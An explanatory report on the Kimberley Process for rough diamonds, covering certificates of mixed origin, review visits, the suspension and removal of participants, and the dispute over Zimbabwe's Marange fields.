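In 2025, participants exported 2.7 times as many carats as the world's mines produced, because a typical rough diamond crosses several borders before anyone cuts it. The UAE and the European Union, neither of which reported any production, issued 72 per cent of all export certificates that year.

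Many certificates cover parcels of mixed origin. Petrova's *The Implementation and Effectiveness of the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* explains that the rules distinguish the country of origin, where the stones were mined, from the country of provenance, the last participant to export them. An Indian buyer of a mixed parcel may know only that it came from Dubai. If investigators later find that rebel stones went through a certain African export office, they cannot tell from the certificate issued after mixing who bought them.

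Mixing also limits what monitors can learn from a trading centre's statistics. They can compare a mining country's exports with its production, but a trading centre has no production and may legitimately export almost any quantity that it has imported or held in stock. At the time of the November 2025 plenary in Dubai, the Civil Society Coalition raised concerns about traceability and mixed-origin certificates, according to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*.

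### Review visits

A visiting team can check what national totals leave out, such as whether customs officers open parcels. Every year, governments and observers nominate experts who know the rules and have worked on applying them. A team usually has five members, drawn from three governments, the industry and civil society. No government or observer may send more than two. The leader should have taken part in earlier visits and, ideally, speak the host's language. A dedicated fund has helped pay for campaigners from poorer countries to join.

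The host government invites the team, and its KP office coordinates the visit, which usually lasts about a working week. The team may visit mines, government offices and the customs posts where diamonds enter and leave. It must also follow up on the previous team's recommendations. On the first visit to the United States, six people spent three days meeting with government and industry in New York and Washington, according to JCK's *First U.S. Kimberley Process Review Visit Takes Place*.

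Three days may be enough to examine an office that handles imports, but a week is very little time to inspect a country where people dig for diamonds along hundreds of miles of river. The host also knows when the inspectors are coming and has agreed where they will go, so the inspectors are unlikely to see a smuggling route in use.

After the visit, the team leader sends a draft report to the KP chair and the government under review, and then a final version to the Working Group on Monitoring. If the team finds serious faults, it recommends changes, and another team may visit before the usual five years have passed. Any penalty needs a separate decision by participants. When there are credible signs of serious non-compliance, the chair can order an extra inspection, called a review mission, on the working group's recommendation. The host government must still agree, as Zimbabwe did in 2009.

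Participants do not seem to be keeping to their own timetable of one review visit to each participant every five years. With 60 participants, that would mean 12 visits a year, but the Working Group on Monitoring finalised only six review visit reports for the 2026 plenary. That year may not be typical, and a report can come out long after the visit.

The inspectors also have conflicts of interest. The UAE sits on the working groups for monitoring and statistics, although its valuations are among the most disputed in the trade. According to the Kimberley Process' *Working Groups* page, the Democratic Republic of the Congo joined the monitoring group in 2008 and Zimbabwe in 2012. Some conflict of interest is unavoidable, because peer reviewers have to be people who run diamond controls, and those people work for governments that trade diamonds. But a government has a reason to review another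 leniently if it expects that government to review it the next year.

### What outsiders may read

All KP members receive the reports from review visits, but the public almost never sees the detailed recommendations. Benson defends this, saying that private meetings allow frank argument and that the aim is to get results and "not simply to name and shame".

Privacy probably helps a team discuss its findings candidly, but it is less clear why the final report must also stay private. The KP published a summary of a visit to Guinea in 2005, which Petrova cited, and peer review continued afterwards. Recommendations can also become public in the statement participants issue at the end of a plenary, but the 2026 plenary ended without one. The latest public summary on the monitoring group's page describes a telephone meeting in March 2013. It lists who took part but not what they discussed.

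Keeping inspection reports secret weakens the system's main incentive. The founders expected a suspect country to invite inspectors to clear its name. If nobody outside the KP can read the report, a good or bad result has little effect on the country's reputation with buyers.

### What peer review has built

Defenders judge the system more by the controls that governments have built because of it than by the frauds it exposes. Before 2003, many countries had no office that weighed, valued and recorded diamond exports. The Civil Society Coalition, which has often criticised the KP, credits it with giving governments a framework for helping one another write mining laws, train police, register miners and value stones.

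After a review team made recommendations to Liberia in 2008, the European Community provided the mining ministry with technical advisers to help carry them out. The World Diamond Council sent experts to help Ghana recognise stones from other countries. Prosecution for weak controls would not have given either country this expertise.

The coalition also points to Sierra Leone, whose official diamond exports rose from about $1 million in 1999 to $141 million in 2007. Much of that rise must have other causes, because the war ended in 2002 and the country had introduced its certificate system in 2000, before the KP began. Peer review may have helped keep the new system running, but the export figures alone can't show how much.

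The record on building offices is more convincing than the record on catching fraud. Benson says that visits helped in most difficult cases, usually because governments feared losing access to the market. Because few reports are public, outsiders have to judge that claim mainly from the cases that became scandals.

### Digital certificates

At the 2024 plenary in Dubai, the UAE demonstrated a digital certificate with a QR code and offered it free to all participants. The certificate can list several countries of mining origin, according to GJEPC's *WDC Drives Digitisation in the Kimberley Process* (2024). The Kimberley Process (2024) described the project as a proof of concept for replacing paper certificates with ones on a blockchain, a shared digital record whose past entries are very hard to alter. It expected the change to prevent forgeries and make the origin of diamonds easier to verify.

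The claim about forgery is plausible. Fake certificates were on the monitoring group's agenda in 2012, and an importer with a scanner could check at once whether the government named on a certificate had issued it. If the system also recorded arrivals, it could match each export with its import within days, whereas the mirror comparison has to wait for national totals. Officials could then investigate a missing parcel while people still remembered it.

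A blockchain does not verify where diamonds came from. An official who is deceived about a parcel's origin or value will enter the false information in the digital record, and the blockchain will preserve it. Listing several mining countries on one certificate would give buyers more information about a mixed parcel, but only if dealers kept track of the stones as they mixed them.

Some governments have tried to trace individual stones from the ground to keep out Russian diamonds, which requires a record that starts at the mine. In artisanal mining, the first buyer may pay cash at the riverside and write nothing down. The KP's working group of diamond experts was still studying how to improve traceability there in 2026.

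## What happens to a participant that breaks the rules?

The Kimberley Process can shut a participant out of the trade in rough diamonds, but it has seldom done so. It removed Lebanon and the Republic of Congo from its list in 2004 and suspended the Central African Republic in 2013. Venezuela agreed to stop trading in 2008, and Côte d'Ivoire came under a UN embargo. Some other governments with serious smuggling problems remained participants while they fixed their controls.

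### From a complaint to a ban

The core document, which the Council of the European Union annexed to its regulation, sets out only the early steps for handling a suspected breach and has no procedure for suspending or expelling a participant. A government that doubts another's controls tells the KP chair, who must inform all participants without delay and start a dialogue. Participants can ask the suspected government for more information. They can also send a review mission if that government agrees to the visit and to the team's size, membership and terms of reference. The team has three weeks to submit a confidential report.

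When a participant fails to comply, a committee of former KP chairs, the World Diamond Council and the Civil Society Coalition now advises the chair, according to the Kimberley Process' *Committee on Participation and Chairmanship*. The committee relies on the findings of the monitoring and statistics groups. In 2007 participants agreed on a way to suspend a country temporarily. A suspended country stays on the list but cannot trade, whereas a removed country has to win readmission. The KP Civil Society Coalition complained that nobody had defined "serious non-compliance", the ground for suspension.

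A decision to act against a participant requires consensus, so one friendly government can block it. The core document also does not exclude the accused government from the decision. A review committee considered changing how the KP makes decisions, but its members could not reach consensus (Kimberley Process, 2013).

In practice a determined chair can press for a mission, circulate a draft decision between plenaries and publish a new list of participants. National authorities then have to act on the list. After the chair removed the Republic of Congo, for example, the European Commission had to amend the EU's own list of countries whose certificates customs officers could accept.

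### How the Republic of Congo lost its place

The Republic of Congo (Congo-Brazzaville) lies across the Congo River from the much larger Democratic Republic of the Congo. It joined the KP in 2003 because its regulations met the requirements on paper. According to Africa Confidential's *Caught out*, it produced about 50,000 carats of diamonds a year but exported between four and five million.

Abbey Chikane, the KP's first chair, led a review mission to the Republic of Congo from 31 May to 4 June 2004, with the government's consent. The team included experts from Canada, Israel, the World Diamond Council and Partnership Africa Canada. It saw no evidence of diamond production, according to the Canadian Mining Journal's *Republic of Congo Dropped from ‘Clean’ Diamond List*.

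*Congo Suspended From World* (Balint-Kurti, 2004) reported the mission's confidential findings, which the Associated Press had obtained. Congo was exporting about 5.2 million carats a year, roughly 100 times its estimated production, and had reported no imports. The investigators concluded that smugglers had brought in virtually all the stones from neighbouring countries. Exporters sent them through Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates to avoid Antwerp's stricter checks. In Switzerland they declared an average value of 98 cents a carat, when the average market price was $75.90.

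On 9 July 2004 Tim Martin, who chaired the Kimberley Process for Canada, announced that the Republic of Congo was no longer a participant. Its government denied the allegations and called the decision arbitrary, and a mining official accused other participants, particularly the Democratic Republic of the Congo, of conspiring against his country. The removal went ahead anyway, so the accused government evidently had no veto in practice. Global Witness' *Kimberley Process Gets Some Teeth* credited Canada's leadership, but the Christian Science Monitor's *Diamond trade cleans up* cautioned that later chairs might be less aggressive.

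Within a month, the Congolese mines minister told parliament that the country had suspended all diamond exports (Golan, 2004). To return, Congo had to account for the origin of its exports and enforce its existing rules, the same minimum standards that every other participant had to meet. Britain offered to consider requests for technical help (Hansard, 2004).

Congo took more than three years to satisfy the other participants. Karel Kovanda, who chaired the KP for the European Commission, spoke of "a very serious domestic effort to put their house in order", as Deibert reported in *Blood Diamonds No Longer Congo-Brazzaville's Best Friend* (2007). Even so, participants readmitted the country "only at the last minute" of their November 2007 plenary, according to The Namibian's *Congo readmitted to Kimberley Process against blood diamonds*. Resuming trade was a separate step, which the committee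 on participation recommended and the Kimberley Process ratified at its 2008 plenary.

Several things made the case easy. Congo mined so few diamonds that the industry lost no important source of supply. Its exports were a hundred times larger than its production, a gap that stockpiles could not explain. No government with influence in the KP was willing to block the removal, and the neighbour whose stones were being smuggled out welcomed it. Congo's government could also fix the problem itself by no longer certifying stones that it knew had not come from its own fields.

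Removing the participant closed one route for smuggled diamonds but did not stop the smuggling at its source. Global Witness warned at the time that smugglers might move diamonds from Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo to "a new smugglers' paradise".

### Lebanon, Côte d'Ivoire and Venezuela

The other exclusions had different causes, and most lasted much longer.

| Country | Out of the trade | Trigger | Result |
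|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon | 2004 to 2005 | No law to apply the scheme | Passed the law and rejoined |
| Republic of Congo | July 2004 to November 2007 | Exports about 100 times production | Tightened controls and rejoined |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 2005 to 2014, under a UN embargo | Rebels held the diamond fields | Rejoined after the war |
| Venezuela | 2008 to 2016, by its own declaration | Smuggling and missing reports | Smuggling continued |
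| Central African Republic | May 2013 to November 2024, with some areas open from 2016 | Rebels overthrew the government | Most stones left illegally |

Lebanon, a trading country, lost its place in the spring of 2004 because its president had not signed the necessary legislation. It passed the law in 2005 and rejoined that autumn. While Lebanon and the Republic of Congo were both outside the club, they could still lawfully trade rough diamonds with each other, but Lebanese dealers could not lawfully resell the stones uncut to Antwerp or India. Global Witness (2005) found Lebanese customs data showing imports of $156 million in rough diamonds from the Republic of Congo. If any of those stones arrived after July 2004, the Congolese minister's claim that exports had stopped was false.

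Côte d'Ivoire's government wanted to comply but did not control the country's diamond mines. After a failed coup in 2002, a rebel group called the Forces Nouvelles held all the diamond areas, and the government itself banned diamond exports. The UN Security Council imposed its own embargo in 2005. UN experts estimated that the fields still produced up to $23 million worth of diamonds a year and that smugglers took them out through neighbouring countries.

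One of these neighbours was Ghana, a KP participant. In November 2006 participants told Ghana to strengthen its controls or risk losing its status, according to the Kimberley Process' *Final Communiqué* (2006). A review mission the following March recommended keeping Ghana in. Until 2011, an independent expert examined every Ghanaian shipment before export to confirm its origin. Legal miners in Ghana could therefore go on selling while the KP dealt with the smuggling. Côte d'Ivoire had to wait until the war ended. By October 2013 a review mission had found that it met the KP's requirements as far as it could under an embargo, and it rejoined in 2014.

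In Venezuela, the government was in control but did not cooperate. Partnership Africa Canada published evidence of smuggling in 2006, and by the 2007 plenary many participants wanted to expel the country. The threat had some effect. Golan (2007) reported that Venezuela then handed in its missing reports and agreed to an inspection. But participants could not reach the consensus needed to expel it. In 2008 Venezuela "separated" from the scheme, keeping its membership but promising not to trade rough diamonds until it had credible controls.

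Years later, Venezuela was still reporting zero exports. The Civil Society Coalition saw overwhelming evidence that people were still mining, and thought most of the stones were probably going to Guyana and Brazil. In 2013, five years after Venezuela's separation, the plenary had to ask the chair to state clearly on the KP's website that the country could not trade. Venezuela nonetheless regained its place in 2016. Brazil had responded very differently when investigators found fraud in its diamond trade in 2006. It stopped its own exports for six months, opened a criminal investigation and reformed its controls.

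### Eleven years in the Central African Republic

In March 2013 a coalition of rebel groups called the Seleka overthrew the government of the Central African Republic. Diamonds had helped to pay for the rebellion, so they were clearly conflict diamonds under the KP's narrow definition. In April the KP chair called for extra vigilance, and on 23 May the KP suspended the country by written procedure. Nhlapo's *Administrative Decision on the Central African Republic* (2013) lists 19 participants, including Russia, as supporters of the suspension. JCK reported that nobody objected.

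The Central African Republic legally exported 371,000 carats of diamonds in 2012, worth $62.1 million. This was about half of its total exports and supplied a fifth of the government's budget, according to Africa Confidential's *Diamonds fund rebels*. The suspension stopped this income, but mining continued. Participants monitored the mining sites by satellite, and asked Cameroon and the two Congos for monthly export data and photographs of shipments to check for Central African diamonds.

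In 2015 the KP agreed to let the Central African Republic export diamonds from "compliant zones". To qualify, an area needed government control, no interference from rebels, enough security for people to move freely, and a system for monitoring and tracing its diamonds. Berbérati, in the south-west, was the first to open. Boda, Carnot and Nola followed in September 2016, according to Gems2Jewellery's *CAR set to increase diamond exports* (2016). Eight districts had qualified by 2019.

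Legal trade hardly recovered. From 2016 to 2020 the country exported less than 50,000 carats a year. At first, KP monitors abroad had to approve each export, and traders complained that the delays made it hard to get steady financing. In 2019 the KP let exporters notify it instead of waiting for approval, and checked the shipments afterwards. Smuggling was simpler than exporting legally and carried little risk. A study described by LandLinks found that no smuggler had suffered consequences in recent years.

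The number of diamonds smuggled out of the Central African Republic is uncertain. *UN Panel Says Illegal Diamond Trafficking Still Financing CAR Conflict* (Max, 2015) reports a UN panel's estimate that smugglers had taken out 140,000 carats, worth $24 million, since the ban began. *Illicit diamond flows from the Central African Republic* (Verbruggen, 2022) estimates smuggling in later years by subtracting legal exports from likely production. It ignores stockpiles because people in this trade need cash quickly.

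| Period | Production, carats a year | Legal exports, carats a year | Smuggled, carats a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2018 | 359,000 | 30,000 | 329,000 |
| 2019 to 2020 | 200,000 | 35,000 | 165,000 |

These figures add up to about 1.3 million smuggled carats over five years, although Verbruggen gave a total of 1.2 million. At the $150 to $200 a carat that legal exports used to fetch, 1.3 million carats would be worth roughly $200 million to $260 million. The production figures are the least reliable, with estimates for individual years ranging from 187,000 to 451,000 carats depending on whether researchers used satellite images, field surveys or older records.

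Even with this uncertainty, the smuggled share of production rose sharply. Before the ban, smugglers took an estimated 20 to 40 per cent. On Verbruggen's figures, they took over 90 per cent from 2016 to 2018 and more than 80 per cent in the next two years. Applying the earlier percentages to legal exports in 2012 gives 90,000 to 250,000 smuggled carats a year, so the quantity probably grew as well. Not all of the smuggled diamonds financed rebels. Large amounts came from the compliant zones, and some licensed buying houses declared only part of their exports.

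Pressure to lift the ban on diamonds from the Central African Republic grew after Russia chaired the KP in 2020 and 2021. In February 2024 Ahmed Bin Sulayem, chairing for the United Arab Emirates, visited the country and urged participants to send a review mission that they had postponed since 2019 for security reasons. South Africa led the mission in September, according to Business Report's *KPCS lifts diamond trade restrictions on Central African Republic after 11 years* (2024). The mission found that the country met the minimum requirements. On 15 November the plenary lifted all restrictions, asking only for progress reports in 2025. JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic* reports that most people in the room stood and cheered.

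The United Nations (2025) reported that military operations since 2021 had reduced armed groups' hold over important gold and diamond areas in the Central African Republic. But the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, wrote in October 2024 that rebels were still fighting the government around mining sites in many rural areas. The Antwerp research institute IPIS thought the plenary's debate had been largely political, with little attention to evidence of this kind (*Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic*).

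### When exclusion changes conduct

Participants have excluded governments that had no diamond law, could not explain their exports or had lost their mines to rebels. None of these countries was among the largest producers or trading centres. Participants have been much more reluctant to act against a government that controls its territory and resists. They never agreed to expel Venezuela, and in 2009 they did not suspend Zimbabwe, although a review mission had recommended it.

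The effect of exclusion depends on whether the government can correct the fault and wants the trade back enough to do so. Lebanon needed to pass a law, and the Republic of Congo needed to control its export office. The Ivorian government improved its controls during the embargo, which suggests the prospect of readmission mattered, but it could not reopen the trade until the war ended. In the Central African Republic, rebels who had made no commitment to the KP could keep a district closed by staying in it. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, but trade bans have had little effect on people who were already selling outside official channels.

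The threat of exclusion can achieve more than exclusion itself. Under threat, Ghana accepted outside experts in its export office and Venezuela produced overdue reports. Such threats work only if governments believe that participants might carry them out. IPIS doubts that they will again, arguing that if the KP cannot recognise conflict diamonds in the Central African Republic, the embargo there was very likely its last.

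### Miners who lose their lawful buyers

Critics of suspension object that it drives small-scale miners towards smugglers. Miners who cannot sell to licensed exporters still need an income, and smugglers can set the price because they are the only buyers left. Evidence from the Central African Republic, where between 150,000 and 300,000 people mine diamonds and gold, largely supports this objection. Miners there received less for their stones because both legal and illegal traders lowered their prices to account for reputational risk. IPIS's *Diamonds, conflict and crime in the Central African Republic*, which draws on interviews with miners, traders and officials, concluded that the embargo often harmed artisanal miners more than armed groups.

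Many diggers moved to gold, which needed no KP certificate and was easier for them to finance themselves. Armed groups then earned more from gold. Falling diamond prices also encouraged the move, so the ban was only part of the reason.

There was still a good reason to suspend the Central African Republic in 2013. The rebels had just taken over the capital and the government that issued KP certificates. Without a suspension, they could have used genuine certificates to export diamonds from the fields they held. The case for keeping the ban is much weaker after 2016, when the country had a constitutional government again and most stones were leaving illegally anyway. By 2024 even the Civil Society Coalition supported lifting it, as did the World Diamond Council, whose president said miners needed legitimate routes to market.

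Ghana's supervised exports were a better way to protect legal miners, but they depended on a government that could keep order in its diamond fields. The compliant zones were an attempt at something similar in a country at war, and they needed quick approvals, honest buyers and prosecutions of smugglers. The KP has no budget to help a suspended country provide these. The United States and the European Union paid for some of the work, but their programmes stalled amid controversy over the Russian mercenary group Wagner's role in the country's diamond trade.

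## Why did Zimbabwe's Marange fields divide the scheme?

Marange is a diamond field in eastern Zimbabwe where soldiers killed more than 200 people in late 2008. Over the next three years, participants in the Kimberley Process (KP) argued over whether to certify its stones. Zimbabwe and its allies pointed out that the soldiers served a recognised government, whereas the KP defines conflict diamonds by their links to rebels. Campaigners and several Western governments thought certifying stones mined under such violence would mislead buyers. Zimbabwe got most of what it wanted, and one of the scheme's founding campaign groups left.

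### The rush and the army's takeover

De Beers held exploration rights at Marange until March 2006. A British company, African Consolidated Resources, then registered claims there. When villagers found diamonds that June, the ruling party, ZANU-PF, declared the fields open to everyone. Police later removed the company's staff despite a magistrate's order, and the government gave the mining rights to the state-owned Zimbabwe Mining Development Corporation.

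Human Rights Watch's *Diamonds in the Rough* (2009) describes what followed. A deputy minister told unlicensed miners to keep digging and sell to the government, but the state buyer paid far less than foreign smugglers. Most stones left the country through Mozambique, South Africa and Harare airport. Police moved in that November to stop illegal mining, but many officers took bribes and ran their own teams of diggers. By October 2008, more than 35,000 people were mining or buying diamonds in Marange.

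On 27 October the army began Operation Hakudzokwi, which means "no return". Soldiers in helicopters fired live ammunition and tear gas at diggers and into villages, while more than 800 soldiers on the ground chased people into the hills. The operation lasted three weeks.

Human Rights Watch interviewed more than 100 people in February 2009 and estimated that soldiers had killed over 200 people. Mortuary staff in Mutare, the nearest city, said soldiers had brought in 107 bodies from Marange in 12 days. Another hospital received 17 bodies. A miner said soldiers had made him help bury 72 people in one grave, and a villager described the burial of 22 more. These counts total 218, which fits the estimate, although the grave counts come from very few witnesses.

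Zimbabwe's money was almost worthless at the time, and the government was struggling to pay its soldiers. An officer told Human Rights Watch that commanders gave the army access to the diamonds because discontented troops threatened ZANU-PF's hold on power. Army units took turns at Marange and forced villagers, including children, to dig for diamonds. Obert Mpofu, the mines minister, told parliament in March 2009 that the police blamed the deaths on diggers fighting one another. That month, he also told police recruits that soldiers and police at Marange were looting diamonds.

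### What the review mission found

Bernhard Esau, Namibia's deputy mines minister, chaired the KP in 2009. After visiting Zimbabwe in March, he urged the government to end the violence but argued that suspending Zimbabwe from the KP would worsen the country's problems without keeping Marange diamonds out of legal trade. Human Rights Watch thought that without suspension the government would have little reason to change.

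The later ban on diamonds from the Central African Republic gives Esau's argument some support, because smuggling continued throughout the ban. But rebels held many of the Central African fields, whereas Zimbabwe's own army held Marange, so Zimbabwe's government was much better able to correct the fault if it wanted the trade.

A review mission led by Kpandel Fayia, Liberia's deputy mines minister, arrived on 30 June. Golan (2009), in *Final KP Review Mission Report Calls Zimbabwe to Suspend Self from KP*, reports that team members saw soldiers using civilians to mine illegally, and three soldiers supervising illegal miners washing gravel. They heard first-hand accounts of killings and saw people with scars from dog bites. They also found a gap of 470,084 carats in the 2008 records, equal to 59 per cent of Zimbabwe's production, up from 30 per cent the year before.

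The mission concluded that government bodies were taking part in the smuggling, so the state was responsible for it. Its interim report in July recommended a suspension of at least six months, IDEX Online reported at the time. The final report asked Zimbabwe to suspend itself until it met the KP's standards, and asked the KP's participation committee to consider measures including suspension. According to Human Rights Watch, the mission wanted the army to leave the fields immediately and the KP to appoint a human rights expert.

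### Were these conflict diamonds?

In July 2009, the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reported that Zimbabwe denied its soldiers had killed anyone and said its stones could not be conflict diamonds because there was no armed conflict. Zimbabwe was right about the wording of the definition. Even Human Rights Watch accepted that Marange diamonds fell outside it "in the strictest sense".

Human Rights Watch wanted participants to interpret the KP's purpose more broadly. The preamble to the core document mentions the "systematic and gross human rights violations" committed in wars over diamonds, and the abuses at Marange were just as serious. Shoppers who avoid blood diamonds presumably object to the killing no matter who does it. Partnership Africa Canada's *Diamonds and Clubs* (2010) called Zimbabwe a crisis of credibility for the KP.

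Governments on the other side had reason to resist this reading. They had joined a scheme against rebel finance, and a broader scheme would have let other countries judge how their police and soldiers behaved. The preamble also describes abuses in wars that diamonds fuelled, so it is a weak basis for punishing a government at peace.

Participants could suspend Zimbabwe without settling this question. Every participant must control its own diamond trade, and a government whose soldiers smuggle diamonds is failing to do so, whether or not any rebels benefit. Zimbabwe's argument about rebels therefore did not answer the charge of smuggling, although it did answer the charge of killing. The Republic of Congo had lost its place in 2004 for the same kind of failure, because it could not account for its exports.

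### A work plan in place of suspension

Esau chaired the plenary at Swakopmund, Namibia, in November 2009. Murisi Zwizwai, Zimbabwe's deputy mines minister, told participants that nobody had been killed. His own party, which had joined ZANU-PF in a power-sharing government that year, later called his comments inaccurate, according to The Zimbabwean.

Participants could not reach a consensus to suspend Zimbabwe. The Kimberley Process's *Administrative Decision* (2009) acknowledged "credible indications of significant non-compliance" and adopted a work plan developed with Zimbabwe. No diamonds could leave Marange until a KP monitor had examined and certified the shipment. The monitor would have unhindered access and visit the relevant sites at least once a month. Zimbabwe also agreed to tighten its border with Mozambique, license small-scale miners and let an independent auditor check what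 had happened to the stones produced since 2007.

The restrictions applied only to Marange, so they were more precise than suspending the whole country and let Zimbabwe's two other diamond mines keep exporting. The plan's main weakness was its timetable for withdrawing the army. Soldiers would leave in phases as investors took over parts of the field and hired their own guards, with no final date. The plan also did not mention killings, forced labour or prosecutions. Annie Dunnebacke of Global Witness blamed weak procedures and "a serious lack of political will" in IDEX Online's *Kimberley Process Fails to Suspend Zimbabwe*.

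### The monitor and the jailed researcher

In early 2010 the KP appointed its first chair, Abbey Chikane, as monitor. He reported that Zimbabwe met the minimum standards and should be allowed to sell its diamonds, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The Kimberley Process and the Chiadzwa Diamonds in Zimbabwe*.

Campaigners objected that Chikane had concentrated on two new joint ventures, Mbada Diamonds and Canadile Miners. These companies worked only a small part of the field, according to *From laggard to leader?*, a history of the dispute by Merket and Weenink (2023) for the research institute IPIS. Neither company had mined before, and both had alleged links to the security services. Human Rights Watch's *Deliberate Chaos*, published that June, found that killings had fallen but the army still controlled most of the fields. A monitor could therefore find good fences and sorting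 rooms at the two companies while soldiers kept running illegal mining nearby.

Farai Maguwu, who headed a research centre in Mutare, met the monitor, Chikane, in May to give him evidence of abuses by soldiers. State agents then raided Maguwu's home and took his computer and passport. Police beat and interrogated members of his family, according to Amnesty International (2010). Maguwu hid before giving himself up on 3 June. Prosecutors accused him of publishing falsehoods to harm the state. They alleged that he had given Chikane a report on unlawful arrests, torture and killings. He denied the allegation, according to FIDH's *Release on bail of Mr Farai Maguwu* (2010).

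Maguwu spent more than a month in custody before a court granted him bail on 12 July. A judge later threw out the charges, as VOA's *Charges Dropped Against Zimbabwe Human Rights Activist* reported. His arrest damaged the monitoring, because anyone else thinking of talking to the KP now had reason to fear prison.

### Deadlock in Tel Aviv

Participants met in Tel Aviv from 21 to 24 June 2010, while Maguwu was still in jail. Western governments, with support from campaigners, wanted to keep the restrictions on Marange. African governments, backed by China, India and Russia, opposed any further limits.

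The talks nearly succeeded. *KP Deadlocked Over Zimbabwe's Marange Fields* (Golan, 2010) reported that the United States, Canada and Australia had joined a broad agreement, but that a late proposal sent everyone back to their original positions. Delegates negotiated until five in the morning and met again that afternoon, but still could not agree.

Public accounts of the failure emphasise different issues. According to Mmegi's *Regulators Fail To Agree On Zimbabwe Diamond Trade* (2010), the closing statement said that delegates could not agree on the monitor's work. The European Parliament (2010) noted that they could not agree on whether to bring human rights into the KP at all. The two issues were connected because Chikane's favourable report was enough to resume exports if only fences, sorting rooms and paperwork counted, but not if the army's conduct counted too.

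The consensus rule had protected Zimbabwe in 2009, when its critics needed every participant's agreement to suspend the country. At the Tel Aviv meeting, the same rule hurt Zimbabwe because exports from Marange remained on hold while participants argued.

Both sides had reasons to compromise. Zimbabwe badly needed money, and the court granted Maguwu bail two days before talks resumed in St Petersburg on 14 July. There, participants allowed two supervised auctions of Marange diamonds. In return, Zimbabwe accepted another review mission, an audit of its stocks, and a local civil society representative to assist the monitor. The auctions took place in August and September, and Zimbabwe's diamond exports rose from $28.9 million in 2009 to $320.2 million in 2010.

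Some of the diamond trade still avoided Marange stones. The Rapaport network called on its more than 10,000 members to boycott them, and two European banks, ABN AMRO and the Antwerp Diamond Bank, refused to finance deals in them.

The new review mission in August 2010 reported progress but also found that soldiers were still smuggling. Campaigners complained that its report left out continuing abuses by police and soldiers. One participant told JCK that the pressure on Zimbabwe had worked. The KP may deserve some credit for better controls at the two companies and for fewer abuses after 2009, but it did not end the massacre, which was over more than seven months before the first mission arrived.

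### The chair clears exports alone

The next dispute was over how the KP could stop exports again. In November 2010 its monitoring group drafted an agreement to let the two companies export, with a "violence clause" that set out how to halt the trade if violence resumed. Zimbabwe thought the clause made it too easy to halt exports. No objection seemed to have arrived by the deadline, so Boaz Hirsch of Israel, the outgoing chair, declared the agreement ratified on 18 January 2011.

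Mathieu Yamba of the Democratic Republic of the Congo then took over as chair. JCK (2011) reported that on 4 February he declared the agreement unratified because Namibia had objected, although nobody could remember receiving Namibia's email. On 19 March he authorised the two companies to export immediately. If participants failed to agree on monitoring, exports would continue until they did, so Zimbabwe's critics now needed a consensus to stop sales that had previously required one.

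Stéphane Chardon, the EU official who led the monitoring group, told participants that there was no consensus and that they needed more talks before anyone could trade the stones. The United States said it still considered the diamonds non-compliant. Dealers had a problem because the KP's chair had cleared stones that two of the largest markets did not accept.

Yamba cleared the exports again in Kinshasa on 23 June. Human Rights Watch (2011) criticised him for requiring no monitoring of abuses, and the Civil Society Coalition walked out of the meeting. According to JCK, the US State Department said the text lacked consensus and exports should not proceed. The World Diamond Council told its members to wait.

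### The Kinshasa decision

The Kinshasa plenary settled the matter in November 2011 by allowing Mbada and Marange Resources, Canadile's successor, to export immediately. Other companies could follow once they met the KP's standards. In a statement carried by Core Sector Communique (2011), the World Diamond Council's president thanked the EU for proposing the agreement and praised the United States and the African governments led by South Africa. The Civil Society Coalition boycotted the plenary for the first time in the KP's history.

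The EU and the United States had wanted stronger safeguards but accepted the deal. Merket and Weenink attribute the outcome to the many participants that opposed restrictions and to the narrow definition of conflict diamonds. They write that exports no longer depended on further monitoring, but some checks continued. A KP monitoring team verified a third company, Anjin Investments, on 17 November, according to the Kimberley Process' *Zimbabwe Annual Report 2011*.

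Anjin is a joint venture between a Chinese construction company and an investment vehicle for the Zimbabwean army. Under the work plan, the army was supposed to withdraw as investors arrived, but in Anjin the army was one of the investors. The KP removed its remaining special measures on Zimbabwe a year later.

### Global Witness leaves, and sanctions remain

On 5 December 2011 Global Witness left the KP, which it had helped to create. The immediate cause was the clearance of Marange diamonds, but the group said the scheme had also not dealt with conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire, had taken no serious action over Venezuela's repeated breaches, and would not stop diamonds fuelling violence in Zimbabwe. Charmian Gooch, a co-founder of the group, feared that ZANU-PF hardliners would use Marange money to intimidate voters at the next election. She called the KP "an accomplice to diamond laundering",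 meaning it helped dealers mix dirty stones with clean ones.

Global Witness wanted governments to make diamond companies check their own supply chains, with independent audits and public reports. Eli Izhakoff, president of the World Diamond Council, replied that nobody could contribute to the process after leaving it, according to Mines and Communities' *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme* (2011). Other members of the Civil Society Coalition stayed. Ian Smillie, who had helped to found the scheme, had already left in 2009, and the diamond trader Martin Rapaport had left in 2010.

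A KP certificate did not make Marange diamonds lawful everywhere. The United States imposed sanctions on Zimbabwean state mining bodies in July 2008. Merket and Weenink describe these sanctions as a response to the lack of KP restrictions, but they began three months before the army's operation. In 2019, American customs officials separately restricted imports of rough diamonds from Marange because they suspected forced labour. The EU lifted its sanctions on the diamond sector in 2013, but the American sanctions were still in force in January 2023.

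These measures and the stones' bad reputation lowered the price without stopping sales. Critics accused Indian buyers of getting discounts of 25 to 40 per cent and then hiding the stones' origin by polishing them in Surat. India's support for Zimbabwe in the KP therefore suited its cutting industry, though this does not prove that Indian officials backed Zimbabwe for that reason.

### Where the money went

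Zimbabwe's official diamond exports reached a record $741 million in 2012, then fell to $448.6 million in 2013. How much more left the country unrecorded is very uncertain. Tendai Biti, a former finance minister, calculated that diamond companies had siphoned off $2 billion a year, the Mail & Guardian reported. That is more than two and a half times official exports in 2012. Biti's figure is probably too high, since the governor of Zimbabwe's central bank had once thought Marange could earn $1.2 billion a year in total.

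The evidence about who profited is stronger. Global Witness' *An Inside Job* (2017) examined five large mining companies at Marange and found that the intelligence service, the military and the government held hidden stakes. It traced money and stones to Dubai, Hong Kong and anonymous companies in Mauritius and the British Virgin Islands. Anjin reportedly lent $98 million in 2011 to build a college for the armed forces.

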